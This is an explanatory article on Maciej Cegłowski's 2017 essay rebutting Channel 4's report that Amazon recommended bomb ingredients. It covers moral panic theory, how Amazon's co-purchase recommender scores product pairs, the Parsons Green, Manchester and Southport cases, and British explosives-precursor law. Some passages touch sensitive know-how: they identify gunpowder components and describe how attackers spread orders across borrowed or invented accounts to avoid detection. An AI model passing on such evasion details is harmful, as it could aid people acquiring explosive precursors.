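# Maciej Cegłowski's "Anatomy of a Moral Panic" and the Amazon bomb-ingredients story

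## The Channel 4 report and Cegłowski's reply

On 18 September 2017 Channel 4 News, a British television news programme, reported that Amazon's website was suggesting the ingredients of explosives to shoppers. Three days earlier a homemade bomb had gone off on a London Underground train at Parsons Green. Other news outlets in Britain and the United States soon picked up the Amazon story. On 20 September the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski published a reply, *Anatomy of a Moral Panic* (2017), on his blog, Idle Words. Cegłowski argued that Channel 4 had mistaken hobbyists and chemistry teachers for bombers, and that the real problem was how online news makes money.

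### What Channel 4 reported

The Channel 4 News report *Potentially deadly bomb ingredients are ‘frequently bought together’ on Amazon* (2017) was about two lists on Amazon's product pages. Both come from a recommender, software that chooses which items to show a person, usually from records of what people bought, viewed or clicked.

The listing for one common chemical offered the other ingredients of black powder under the heading "Frequently bought together". Black powder is the traditional gunpowder that people now use in fireworks, model rockets and antique firearms. The listing for another chemical offered the rest of the ingredients for thermite, a metal-powder mixture that burns very hot but does not detonate. Channel 4 noted that Amazon groups all its other goods the same way.

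The listings for some of these chemicals showed steel ball bearings, push-button switches, and battery connectors and cables under the heading "Customers who bought this item also bought". Channel 4 described the ball bearings as "often used as shrapnel in explosive devices". Elsewhere on the site, the reporters found listings for igniter cord and an electronic ignition system that works at a distance. Their opening summary, however, grouped the ignition equipment with the ball bearings as items that Amazon in some cases promoted on the same page as the chemicals.

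The reporters also filled a shopping basket with up to 45 kg of ingredients for black powder but did not buy them. According to Channel 4 News, British law at the time allowed an individual to make up to 100 g of black powder for private use, but not to store it. The report acknowledged that many of the ingredients were legal to buy and sell, but said prosecutors had won cases against people who bought several chemicals together with the electronic components needed for an explosive.

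The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, listed only one of the chemicals as a "regulated substance", which made it illegal to possess without a licence or to supply without checking that the buyer had one. The complaint about this chemical was that Amazon offered it for sale, regardless of what its software recommended alongside it. Channel 4 withheld the names of all the chemicals and said that experts had verified them.

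Yvette Cooper, who chaired the House of Commons home affairs committee, called the findings "very disturbing". Amazon at first replied that all products had to comply with its selling guidelines and British law, and that it would work with the police if they needed help. By 20 September, it had issued a new statement, quoted in a Reuters story carried by Fortune, *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017). The company said that "in light of recent events" it was reviewing its website so that these products would appear "in an appropriate manner". In it, Amazon did not specify any changes or explain how the groupings had come about. Reuters reported the review alongside the Underground bombing of the previous Friday, which had injured 30 people.

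### Maciej Cegłowski

In *This Guy Right Here*, a short note about himself, Cegłowski says that he was born in Warsaw in 1975, moved to the United States at six, and is "an ex-painter and computer guy". He has written Idle Words, mostly about travel and food, since 2002, and has run Pinboard, a paid bookmarking site, on his own since 2009. His online curriculum vitae lists testimony to the US Senate on data privacy and two recommenders he built earlier in his career, one for music and one for an events site, so he had made the kind of software he was writing about. He was also a known critic of online surveillance. According to a speaker biography, SASE's *Maciej Cegłowski*, he believes that automated web advertising encourages surveillance and has compared companies' stores of user data to the archives of Communist secret police.

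Cegłowski had already criticised misplaced fear of machines in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb that October. He argued that the case for fearing a runaway machine intelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made it, rests on unwarranted assumptions about what intelligence is and what minds want. He told the audience that the pressing questions about machine learning were how people can use it to exploit other people, how careless builders introduce immoral behaviour into automated systems, and what surveillance does to the balance of power.

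### The argument of the essay

Cegłowski first identified the compound that Channel 4 had withheld from the black powder story as potassium nitrate, which is used to cure meat. Amazon's page for it did suggest the other two ingredients of gunpowder, which he called a thousand-year-old technology. He then said, with some sarcasm, that the report implied a recommender was turning home cooks away from corned beef and towards bombs and, worse, that enough people must already be buying bomb parts on Amazon for the software to have detected the pattern.

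Cegłowski wrote that a few more minutes of clicking would have led the reporters to a community of hobbyists. These hobbyists legally mill small amounts of black powder at home for fireworks, model rockets and old guns, and occasionally to blow up tree stumps.

Cegłowski considered the ball bearings the most spectacular part of the report. Hobbyists grind their powder in a ball mill, a rotating drum with steel balls inside, so people who buy the ingredients tend to buy the balls too. He found this no more shocking than offering a pepper mill to someone buying peppercorns. He called the idea that the bearings were being bought as shrapnel "a reporter's fantasy", because bomb-makers could not conceivably be buying enough on Amazon to train an algorithm to make the suggestion.

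Cegłowski then turned to the report's section on thermite, which was based on magnesium ribbon. As far as he could tell, the main consumer use of thermite is in laboratory demonstrations and recreational chemistry. High school teachers perform the reaction in class as a reward for a dull unit. He stressed that thermite is not an explosive, and concluded that Channel 4 had discovered only that "fireworks enthusiasts and chemistry teachers shop on Amazon".

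Midway through the Idle Words essay, Cegłowski posed a series of rhetorical questions about motive and scale. He asked how a shopping suggestion would turn an innocent buyer of sulfur into a bomber, and whether Channel 4 supposed that instructions for explosives were so hard to find online that people had to work them out by trial and error in a shop. He also asked how far Amazon's duty of care extends. Its page for household ammonia recommended bleach, and mixing the two produces a deadly gas, yet nobody would say that Amazon was urging its customers to poison people. For an algorithm to suggest shrapnel to people who buy sulfur, he argued, thousands or tens of thousands of customers would have to be putting both in their baskets. He asked where all these black powder bombers were, and why any of them would order through an account tied to a real name.

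Cegłowski thought a more responsible report would have told viewers that bombers do not favour black powder. The terrorists behind the recent London attacks had preferred TATP, a homemade explosive unrelated to the products in the story, and the Boston Marathon bomber had taken ready-made powder from fireworks. The people who buy the ingredients online and mill them with care were therefore "harmless musket owners and rocket nerds", who would now have more trouble doing so.

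Cegłowski then reviewed coverage by five other outlets. He found repeated claims or new errors at four and praised only the BBC, which had consulted outside experts. One writer he complained to cited a short deadline and the coverage in other mainstream outlets.

Cegłowski then argued that algorithms threaten journalism more than they threaten Amazon's shoppers. Google and Facebook dominate online advertising, so a publisher's income depends on whether its stories spread on social media. Editors therefore judge writers by how each story performs, and writers have a strong incentive to make stories more striking and little time to check them. Coverage of technical subjects suffers most, because publishers assign it to junior freelancers on tight deadlines. Mistakes carry no real penalty, and publishers make corrections quietly, if at all. Once rival outlets have copied a story, the amount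 of coverage makes it look sound. He also cited a Guardian article from earlier in 2017 about a secure messaging app. The paper amended it only after six months of pressure from security experts, even though the Guardian, unlike many outlets, had an independent editor to hear complaints.

In his closing paragraphs, Cegłowski wrote that a panic of this kind harms rocket builders, but he thought it did greater harm to journalists, because it distracts and discredits them when the public needs them as a check on the powerful. He wrote that the real story of machine learning was that companies were using it on a vast scale, with little ethical oversight, for a business model that "relies entirely on psychological manipulation and mass surveillance". In his view, they were selling the highest bidder the capacity to manipulate people, and this had already affected elections and the press itself.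 He considered this, along with climate change, the biggest news story of the early 21st century, and feared that reporters who depend on online publishing for a living would lose the ability to cover it.

### What "moral panic" means

Cegłowski used "moral panic" in his title and again near the end, but never defined it. The term generally means a burst of disproportionate public alarm about a group or thing cast as a danger to society. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its academic sense in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to seaside fights in the early 1960s between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers.

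In *Moral Panic Analysis*, Critcher (2008) divides Cohen's account into six steps. First, a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media then present it in a stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities develop ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Finally, the condition disappears, fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen did not regard this sequence as inevitable. Some panics survive only in folklore, while others lead to new laws.

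The media matter most near the start of a moral panic. In Cohen's study, newspapers exaggerated who had done what, predicted dire consequences if nobody acted, and turned the words "Mod" and "Rocker" into signs of danger. Critcher points out that Cohen attributed this to the normal practice of making news, not to a conspiracy among journalists.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, also sociologists, set out five criteria in 1994 for recognising a moral panic.

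- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Researchers can look for this in opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society, which makes its members what Cohen called "folk devils".
- Consensus: society, or at least some definite part of it, broadly agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group's wrongdoing causes it.
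- Disproportionality: public concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and subsides as quickly.

For Cohen, journalists are sometimes the main instigators of a panic, and no panic succeeds without their support. Goode and Ben-Yehuda focus on campaigners and interest groups, and treat the press mainly as a channel for other people's claims. Cegłowski's use of the term is closer to Cohen's because he traces the alarm to newsroom routines, but he adds an economic cause that Cohen, writing about the newspapers of the 1960s, could not have had in mind.

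Goode and Ben-Yehuda rest the concept of moral panic on disproportionality, the criterion that critics attack most. The critics object that nobody can measure fear and harm on a common scale. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) answers with practical clues: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, and reporters who do not look for evidence that the harm is happening. His main example is the alarm over LSD in the 1960s, when a weak study linking the drug to chromosome damage was widely reported and a careful refutation four years later drew far less attention. Goode adds that an activity can be dangerous even when people overreact to it.

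He also finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and the Amazon story has no obvious one. Channel 4 identified no bomber who had shopped from these lists, and it criticised a company and its software. The story may be closer to a "techno-panic", a term for alarm over new media that Walsh discusses in *Social media and moral panics* (2020), although such alarm is usually about what the technology will do to the young. Walsh also argues that social media platforms help panics spread by favouring content likely to provoke strong emotion, which is close to Cegłowski's complaint about clicks.

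Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the five criteria omit two things that Cohen considered essential. The reaction must have a moral side, including some soul-searching, and people must see the conduct as a symptom of a wider problem. Garland also observes that "moral panic" has become a stock phrase for dismissing an alarm in public debate as overblown. Anyone who uses it that way still has to show that the alarm exceeds the threat. Cegłowski's case for this depends heavily on his claim that bombers are far too few to have shaped what Amazon recommends.

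## How Amazon links products, and how many buyers it takes

Cegłowski claims that a suggestion like the ball bearings takes thousands or tens of thousands of buyers. Amazon's engineers have published enough about their recommender to test this claim. The number depends mainly on how often the two products sell, and it can be very small for products that rarely sell.

### From purchase records to a list

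Early recommendation software looked for customers whose purchases resembled a shopper's own and suggested what those customers had bought. Amazon's engineers compared products instead, a method that *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) calls item-to-item collaborative filtering. "Collaborative filtering" means predicting what one person will want from the behaviour of many others.

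*The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, an article on the Amazon Science website, gives two reasons for the change. Amazon's staff found by experiment that analysing purchases product by product gave better recommendations. This method was also much faster, whereas comparing a visitor with the whole customer database would take too long during a visit.

The method has four steps.

1. The software collects purchase records, which show who bought what.
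2. For each pair of products, it counts the customers who bought both. This is a co-purchase, whether the two products were in one basket or the customer bought them months apart.
3. It compares that count with the number of shared buyers that chance alone would produce, and gives the pair a score.
4. For each product, it ranks the others by score and keeps the top of the list.

Amazon does this work in advance, so the site only has to look up a stored list when a shopper opens a page. According to Linden and colleagues, the lookup time does not depend on the number of customers or the size of the catalogue.

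Without the third step, the lists would fill with bestsellers, since almost any group of shoppers includes some who bought one. Amazon therefore looks for pairs of products where buyers of one are "unusually likely" to buy the other, in the words of Amazon Science.

### What chance would predict

To tell whether buyers of product X buy product Y unusually often, the software needs to estimate how many of them would buy Y if the two products were unrelated. The simplest estimate assumes that X's buyers are as likely to have bought Y as customers in general. *Automated selection of three of more items to recommend as a bundle* (Chanda, Smith and Whitman, 2013), an Amazon patent, includes this estimate among several options. But it is too low, because people who buy a lot are over-represented among the buyers of any product. X's buyers are therefore more likely than the average customer to have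 bought Y, even if the products are unrelated.

Brent Smith and Greg Linden gave a better estimate in *Two Decades of Recommender Systems at Amazon.com* (2017), a retrospective on the method. Martinez (2017), in *Amazon*, a survey for the IEEE Computer Society, describes their formula as allowing for each X-buyer's "multiple opportunities" to buy Y:

Expected shared buyers = the sum, over every buyer of X, of 1 − (1 − P_Y)^n

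Here P_Y is Y's share of all purchases on the site, and n is the number of other purchases the buyer has made. The chance that any one purchase is not Y is 1 − P_Y. Raising that to the power n gives the chance that none of the buyer's other purchases was Y, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one was. Adding these chances for all buyers of X gives the number who would own Y by coincidence. Another Amazon patent, *System for detecting probabilistic associations between items*, also covers using each buyer's number of other purchases to estimate coincidental purchases.

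An invented example shows how much the number of shared buyers expected by chance depends on P_Y. Suppose 400 people have bought a niche product, X, and each has made 50 other purchases. If Y accounts for one in every 200,000 purchases on the site, each buyer has about a 0.025% chance of having bought it by coincidence, so the expected number of shared buyers is 0.1. If Y accounts for one in every 500 purchases, each buyer's chance rises to about 9.5%, and the expected number to 38.

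| Illustrative case | Expected shared buyers | Actual shared buyers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is 1 in 200,000 purchases | 0.1 | 8 | 25 |
| Y is 1 in 500 purchases | 38 | 40 | 0.3 |

The score in the last column is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the square root of the expected number. Smith and Linden offered this as a reasonable compromise, because the plain difference favours popular products and the percentage difference favours obscure ones. On this measure, eight shared buyers indicate a strong link for a rare product, while 40 indicate almost no link for a common one.

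### Does it take thousands?

In the first case, only 400 people had bought X. A rule that required thousands of shared buyers would leave X, and most slow-selling goods in a very large catalogue, with no suggestions. So Cegłowski's inference fails as a general rule, though it holds for mass-market products. If 100,000 people had bought X and Y still made up one in 500 purchases, chance alone would predict about 9,500 shared buyers, and a real link would need more. Powdered chemicals and bags of steel balls are unlikely to sell on that scale, although Amazon has not published their sales figures.

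A count of shared buyers can also be too small to trust. Suppose that 100,000 other products sell as rarely as Y in the first case. By coincidence alone, about 15 of them would share three or more buyers with X, but probably none would share four. So a link based on two or three shared buyers is often a coincidence, while one based on eight almost certainly is not. This assumes that customers buy independently of one another, which is not quite true, since a single project or gift guide can lead people to buy the same odd assortment.

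Amazon can deal with such accidents by setting a minimum count. A design from the late 1990s dropped any pair of products with fewer than three customers in common, and left out products that fewer than about 15 people had bought. Amazon has not disclosed what minimum, if any, it applied in 2017. If the minimum was in the hundreds, Cegłowski's estimate would be more accurate, but a threshold that high would have left much of the catalogue without suggestions.

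The best outside evidence from the time is an interview in the BBC's *Is Amazon recommending bomb ingredients?*, published the same week. Owen Miller, a former Amazon software engineer, said that a "significant number" of people would have had to buy the goods together, and that the system works on probability, "so it is difficult to say exactly". He gave the example that a few people buying Post-it notes and blue shoes would not produce a recommendation. That fits the formula, because both are common purchases and a few people would buy both by chance. The example does not show what happens with two products that hardly anyone buys. The BBC also asked Amazon how many buyers it takes, but the company did not reply.

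Cegłowski cited this article to support his case, writing on Idle Words that the BBC's experts had "correctly" noted that "large numbers of people" would have to buy the items in combination. Miller was more cautious and never suggested that it would take thousands of buyers.

A group of three products can appear under the heading "Frequently bought together" even if no customer has ever bought all three. In the patent by Chanda and colleagues, the software starts with the product on the page, picks the one most closely related to it, and then looks for a third related to both. If the links between the three pairs are strong enough, the software can offer the trio as a bundle, and the patent explicitly allows this "without regard to" how often anyone buys the whole set. The engineers wanted this method because it finds many more bundles in the same records than a search for customers who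 bought all three.

The three ingredients of black powder could have been grouped this way if some customers bought the first and second, others the second and third, and others the first and third. The heading is only a choice of wording in the patent, where Chanda and colleagues list "better together" and "useful in combination" as alternatives. A patent describes what a company might build, and Amazon has not confirmed that its British site worked like this in September 2017. Even so, the word "frequently" was weak evidence that many people were buying the set.

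Customers also don't have to buy the two products in a single order, as Cegłowski assumed they did. Chanda and colleagues describe versions that count two purchases only if the customer made them within an hour, a day, a week or a month, and versions with no time limit. With no limit, someone who buys a chemical in March and steel balls in June counts as a buyer of both.

All this weakens Cegłowski's argument that bomb-makers are too few to train the software, since eight customers of any kind might be enough for rare products. It also weakens the alarming reading of Channel 4's report, because a suggestion that needs only a handful of buyers does not show that many people are making bombs. The number of shared buyers also does not indicate who they were.

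### What the method cannot see

In its basic form, item-to-item filtering needs only a code for each product and a record of which customers bought it, so it has no information about what the product is made of or what anyone intends to do with it. Cegłowski's comparison with peppercorns and a pepper mill is accurate on this point. If enough people who buy peppercorns also buy a mill, the software links the two, even if they all buy the mill to grind coffee.

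Cegłowski's example of ammonia and bleach involves a real danger that Amazon's software also cannot detect. The software probably paired the two products because people who stock up on one cleaning product stock up on others. Their purchase records do not show that the two are dangerous to mix, or whether customers keep them apart. The example supports Cegłowski's claim that a suggestion reveals no intent by Amazon, but it also shows that the software can pair hazardous products without anyone at the company having considered whether it should.

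Amazon's engineers planned some checks. Chanda and colleagues suggest blocking a bundle when the products' prices or categories imply that they do not belong together, or when shoppers respond badly to it. In their design, a shopper can untick one item before adding the rest to the basket. If enough shoppers do this, the software adds the pairing to a list of combinations to avoid. These checks test whether customers want the products together, so ammonia and bleach, or the ingredients of black powder, would pass easily if their buyers were satisfied.

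A safety check has to come from outside the purchase data. Miller told the BBC that Amazon could filter its recommendations and already had an internal "blacklist of keywords". But he thought any banned words would have to relate specifically to bombing. This is a serious limitation because the names of ordinary chemicals and hardware do not. To catch a dangerous combination of innocent products, someone would have to identify it first and set the software to suppress it.

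### Do suggestions change what people buy?

Channel 4's report would matter more if Amazon's suggestions led people to products they would otherwise never have looked at. Counting clicks does not show this, because someone shopping for winter gloves who clicks on a suggested hat may have been planning to look for a hat anyway.

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to separate the two kinds of click on Amazon's American site. They used records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. The records covered 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products between September 2013 and May 2014. About 30% of those visits came from clicks on recommendations.

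The researchers looked for days on which one product suddenly drew at least five times its usual traffic while direct visits to the products listed beside it stayed roughly level. For example, a book might get many more visitors after its author appears on television. If those visitors also search for the author's older books, interest in both has risen together and the researchers can't use the case. If direct visits to the products listed beside the book hold steady, the extra clicks on them probably come from the listing itself.

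Suppose 200 extra people visit a page and six of them click on a suggestion. The suggestions then cause a click on about 3% of visits, close to the rate Sharma and colleagues found. If the page normally has 100 visits and 12 such clicks, the suggestions cause about three of them, and the other nine shoppers would have found the product another way. Across more than 4,000 products, the researchers concluded that at least 75% of clicks on "Customers who bought this also bought" would probably have happened anyway.

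They regarded the remaining quarter as an upper limit, because shoppers would search harder if Amazon removed its recommendations altogether. If that share applies to all recommendation traffic, the recommender caused about 8% of product page views. This agrees fairly well with a 2012 experiment they cite. A Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to only some of its 600,000 users, and those users viewed 5–9% more pages than the rest. Sharma and colleagues also cite a 2009 trial with 155,000 customers of a mobile games shop, which estimated that personalised recommendations could have raised sales by up to 3.6%.

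These effects are real but modest, and they are hard to apply to the chemicals in Channel 4's report. The Amazon study measured page views because the toolbar could not identify purchases on encrypted pages. Its sample leaned towards popular products and e-books, and towards shoppers with a strong interest in what they were viewing. The effects might differ for a slow-selling chemical. If someone already means to make black powder, for whatever purpose, a suggestion mostly saves them a search. None of these studies measured whether a suggestion can give a person a new purpose, the possibility that Cegłowski mocked.

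That possibility is more plausible for books, which, unlike a bag of sulfur, can persuade people. *Recommended Reading* (2021), a briefing from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, looked at what Amazon listed beside books about conspiracy theories and the far right. The researchers browsed without logging in and cleared their cookies so that earlier activity would not shape the results. On the page for an anti-vaccine book, they found suggestions for books on COVID-19 conspiracies, a supposed new world order and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about American politics. The page for a novel by Jason Köhne, whom the Southern Poverty Law Center has described as a white nationalist, led to openly fascist and white nationalist works.

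Köhne had urged his supporters to promote the novel to reach voters who backed Donald Trump. If a few shared buyers can link two slow-selling books, a committed group of readers could help decide what newcomers see next to the novel, even without meaning to manipulate anything. As with the extremist books, a small and unusual set of customers may have shaped the black powder listings, which anyone could open.

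The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wrote that Amazon's algorithms "drive users deeper" into conspiratorial content. Its evidence shows which books Amazon displayed, and the institute describes its examples as illustrative. It did not measure whether anyone clicked, bought or changed their mind, and someone who visits the page of one such book may well have looked for others without the recommendations. The institute argues that Amazon could stop recommending such books without banning them, and this proposal does not depend on the size of the effect. Amazon could treat hazardous chemicals the same way.

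Both studies describe Amazon as it was some years ago, and the 2003 method is now only one part of a larger system. Smith and Linden, whom Martinez quotes, wrote in 2017 that engineers had adapted the original algorithm to account for how recent purchases were and the order in which people made them. A list of Amazon's research on the ACM RecSys Wiki, a reference site for specialists in recommenders, includes work on neural networks that turn each product into a numerical description. Such software can connect products that few or no customers have bought together. By 2021, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, some of the panels on Amazon's book pages were paid advertisements under headings such as "Products related to this item". A product may appear in one of those panels regardless of what other customers have bought.

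## What the purchases showed about the buyers

Amazon's software links products without information about why people bought them. Channel 4 hinted that the buyers were bombers, and Cegłowski replied that they were hobbyists and chemistry teachers. His guess was more likely for most buyers, because harmless uses of these goods are far more common than bombings. But he also said that everyone who buys the ingredients online and mills them was harmless, and he doubted that a bomber would shop through an account tied to a real name. Two days later, a court heard evidence against that second point. British law also restricts hobbyists more than he supposed.

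### The ball mill, the classroom and the missing parts

The ball mill is a plausible explanation for the steel balls, but Cegłowski's Idle Words post gave no sales figures and quoted no hobbyist who had bought them. Steel balls are also used in bicycle hubs and slingshots, and Amazon may need only a handful of shared buyers to link slow-selling products. The ball mill explanation shows that the suggestion could have arisen without any bombers, but it does not establish who the buyers were.

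Cegłowski was more careful about thermite, writing that its main consumer use was in demonstrations and recreational chemistry "as far as I can tell". He then overstated the point by claiming that the reaction takes place in every high school chemistry classroom. Even if most teachers did perform it, that would be little evidence about Amazon's customers, because schools can order from laboratory suppliers. He was right that thermite does not detonate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does list guidance on making, storing and carrying thermites among the explosives pages on its website. That does not make thermite an explosive, but it suggests that the regulator sees it as more than a classroom demonstration.

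Cegłowski's summary of the Channel 4 report mentioned detonators and cables along with the ball bearings, but he explained only the bearings. He could have added that push-button switches and battery connectors also have an ordinary use, since people who launch model rockets or set off fireworks often use an electrical circuit so that they can stand well back. The electronic parts needed an explanation more than the bearings did, because Channel 4 had pointed to successful prosecutions of people who bought chemicals together with electronic components.

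Cegłowski also never mentioned the chemical that the Home Office listed as regulated. Buyers needed a licence for it whether they were building rockets or bombs, so showing that they were harmless did not answer the complaint that Amazon was offering it for sale.

### What British law allowed

The United Kingdom's legal exemption for black powder is narrower than either Cegłowski or Channel 4 described. Cegłowski wrote that people could legally make and possess up to 100 g. Channel 4 said that they could make this much for private use but could not store it.

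Anyone who manufactures explosives in Britain normally needs a licence. HSE's *Manufacturing explosives* refers to regulation 6 of the Explosives Regulations 2014 for the exceptions. One covers laboratory analysis, testing, demonstration and experimentation, as long as no more than 100 g in total is being made at any time. It excludes explosives meant for practical use or for supply to others. It also does not allow anyone to acquire or keep explosives without a certificate where the regulations require one.

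The exemption therefore covered a person who made a little black powder to see how it burned. On a plain reading, it did not cover someone who made the powder to fire an antique gun, launch a rocket or remove a tree stump, because those are practical uses. Cegłowski gave these same uses as examples of a safe and legal hobby.

There was also a risk of prosecution. Under section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act 1883, a person who makes or has an explosive in suspicious circumstances commits an offence unless they can show that they did so for a "lawful object". According to a press summary from the UK Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal had ruled in 2009 that experimentation and self-education were not lawful objects. That ruling still bound trial judges when Cegłowski published his essay.

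The Supreme Court reversed it in 2020 in the case of a man named Copeland, who had made a high explosive and said he did so out of interest and for education and experiment. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), the majority noted that an 1875 act had treated private experimentation with explosives as legitimate. The Independent reported that prosecutors then offered no evidence on the main charges, though Copeland admitted acquiring an explosive without a certificate. Later that year, in *Flint & Anor, R v*, Lord Justice Fulford discussed how hard the defence could still be to establish.

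In January 2026 Judge Mayo sentenced Harry Whittaker to a total of 45 months in prison for explosives and poisons offences (*R v Harry Whittaker sentencing remarks*, Mayo, 2026). A jury had convicted him on four explosives counts, one of which concerned black powder and firework components in his garden shed. Mayo could not be sure that Whittaker had a settled plan to hurt anyone. But Whittaker had talked about violence against racial and religious groups, built a crude explosive device, and kept dangerous chemicals in squalid conditions close to his neighbours while addicted to heroin. He was nothing like the musket owners Cegłowski had in mind, but some of his materials were the same as theirs, so a list of ingredients without these circumstances would not have distinguished him from them.

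### Bombers who shopped on Amazon

Cegłowski asked why "an aspiring bomber" would use an online shopping cart tied to their real identity. On 22 September 2017, two days after Cegłowski published the essay, Ahmed Hassan appeared in court over the Parsons Green bomb. The prosecutor said the explosive's ingredients had come from websites including Amazon, according to the South China Morning Post's *Teen charged over London bomb bought components on Amazon and packed device*.

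Hassan's trial opened the following March. Dearden (2018) reported in *Parsons Green attack* that Brooklands College in Surrey had named him student of the year and given him a £20 Amazon voucher, which the jury heard he spent on chemicals for the bomb. In *The Queen -v- Ahmed Hassan*, the judge, Haddon-Cave (2018), found that the voucher had paid for the first ingredient. Hassan had another sent to the address of a friend who knew nothing of the plan. He made some effort to avoid being traced, but still used a large, traceable retailer and a prize awarded to him by name.

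The brothers behind the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people in May 2017, hid their purchases more thoroughly. According to Gardham's *Could MI5 have stopped the Manchester Arena bombing?*, Salman and Hashem Abedi persuaded two cousins and a friend to buy one chemical for them on Amazon by lying about what it was for. They then opened Amazon accounts in invented names and paid for another chemical with friends' bank details. The jury at Hashem Abedi's trial heard that an acquaintance whose order failed for lack of funds asked his father for help. The father refused because he knew the chemical could be used in explosives (Dearden 2020, *Hashem Abedi trial*).

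The Abedis bought their chemicals some months before Cegłowski wrote, but he could not have known most of these details, which emerged later. They show that some attackers risk shopping under their own names while others borrow or invent an identity, and both are good answers to his question.

In other respects the same evidence supports Cegłowski. Both bombs used TATP, which he had said was the explosive in the recent London attacks, rather than black powder or thermite. The Jersey Evening Post's *Parsons Green bomb made of online and supermarket ingredients* reports that Hassan told the court he had looked up TATP on Wikipedia and watched YouTube videos of people making it. Gardham writes that the Abedi brothers almost certainly followed a video made by the Islamic State group. Hassan went to two supermarkets for metal to use as shrapnel.

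These accounts contain no report of an Amazon suggestion leading an attacker to a product. For Parsons Green, that is only limited evidence that suggestions played no part, because Hassan had wiped his laptop and investigators could not recover his browsing history. Amazon's records might show what the site suggested to him, but neither the judge nor the press reports mention any such records. Still, Hassan had already researched the ingredients elsewhere, so he had little need for suggestions about what to buy.

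### One attacker among 10,000 buyers

Two attacks show that bombers sometimes buy from Amazon, but they are very weak evidence about a typical customer for the same goods. How likely that customer is to be an attacker depends on the base rate, which is the share of attackers among all buyers before considering other clues.

Suppose 10,000 people buy a certain pair of products and one of them is planning an attack. A program that screens all the orders always flags the attacker, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other buyers.

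- The other buyers number 9,999, and 1% of them is about 100 people.
- The program therefore flags about 101 people, and only one is the attacker.
- The chance that any flagged customer is the attacker is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

The program clears 99% of innocent customers, but nearly everyone it flags is still innocent. To reduce the false alarms to one, it would have to flag only one innocent buyer in 10,000.

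A second clue can narrow the list. Suppose the attacker also sent the goods to somebody else's address, and 5% of the innocent people on the list did the same. Checking for this would cut the list from 101 people to about six. But it would miss any attacker who used his own address, so a stricter screen produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

Whether 100 false alarms is too many depends on how each one is followed up. If a trained person spends a few minutes looking at each order, that many may be acceptable to stop a bombing. Police searches of 100 homes would be much harder to justify, and the people affected would include the rocket builders Cegłowski was worried about.

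The assumption that the program always catches the attacker is also generous. The Abedi brothers spread their orders across several people's accounts, so a program that checked one account at a time might never have detected the whole combination. For the same reason, their orders would have contributed little to Amazon's suggestions, which depend on one customer buying both products.

Human investigators face this problem too. Gardham reports that the security service MI5 received intelligence about the Manchester purchases before the attack, but that it was "not straightforward" and MI5 did not act on it at once. A suspicious order can have a criminal explanation unrelated to terrorism. One of the chemicals is also used to grow cannabis, and some of the brothers' friends were dealing drugs.

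### Who has to watch for suspicious purchases

British law concentrates on particular chemicals. The Poisons Act 1972 covers poisons and explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also make explosives. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in July 2024, describes how the Act works. Customers need a licence to buy a "regulated" substance but not a "reportable" one, which the seller must monitor for suspicious activity. Retailers such as Amazon must report suspicious transactions involving either kind, including any that seem unusual, and the Home Office issues guidance on recognising them.

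That is harder online. Lawyers for bereaved families told the Manchester bombing inquiry that many of the official warning signs, such as a buyer's demeanour or apparent ignorance, would not show up in an internet sale. The chair, Sir John Saunders, chose not to make a recommendation on precursors because he was satisfied that a parliamentary committee was already pursuing the subject. After Hassan's trial, the Jersey Evening Post quoted Dean Haydon, head of the Metropolitan Police's counter-terrorism command, as saying that the authorities were looking at a system for internet companies like the one banks use to report suspicious payments.

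An online retailer does have one advantage over a shop assistant, because it has a record of everything an account has bought. For example, in early 2022 the Southport attacker, then a child, ordered laboratory equipment and seeds containing the poison ricin from Amazon. He paid with a card in his own full name but had some of the goods sent to a neighbour's address under his father's name. After the attack, police found a crude preparation of ricin in his bedroom. He had not used it, and had killed the girls with a kitchen knife, also from Amazon. The sentencing judge was sure that he had followed instructions in a terrorist document he had downloaded.

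The seeds are legal to buy and are not on either list, so Amazon had no duty to report the orders. In closing submissions to the Southport Inquiry in November 2025, Amazon said that it had the technical ability to monitor combinations of products that are legal to sell, but that it "would not typically do so". It said that, as a retailer, it was not an expert in law enforcement and would look to the government for guidance on which combinations mattered. That reason is fair up to a point, because sales records alone do not show which combinations are dangerous, but it meant that Amazon was waiting for the government to tell it what to look for.

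The Southport Inquiry's chair, Sir Adrian Fulford, thought there was a case for systems that detect suspicious patterns of purchases. He did not recommend one straight away, because many worrying items have legitimate uses and he expected such systems to be complex. The inquiry left the question to its second phase, which is to consider combinations of purchases, dangerous but legal goods, and behaviour such as changing names and addresses. Looking at several signs together fits the screening example, where a second clue cut the list of flagged customers from 101 to about six.

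The government agreed with all 67 of the inquiry's recommendations in July 2026. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) leaves suspicious combinations to the second phase, due to report in spring 2027. The department had finished a review of how the seeds are sold, and ministers had asked for further work on the options, which include voluntary measures and regulation. Nine years after the Channel 4 report, Britain requires retailers to report suspicious sales of listed chemicals but has not decided whether they should also look for dangerous combinations of unlisted goods.

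### Amazon's duty of care

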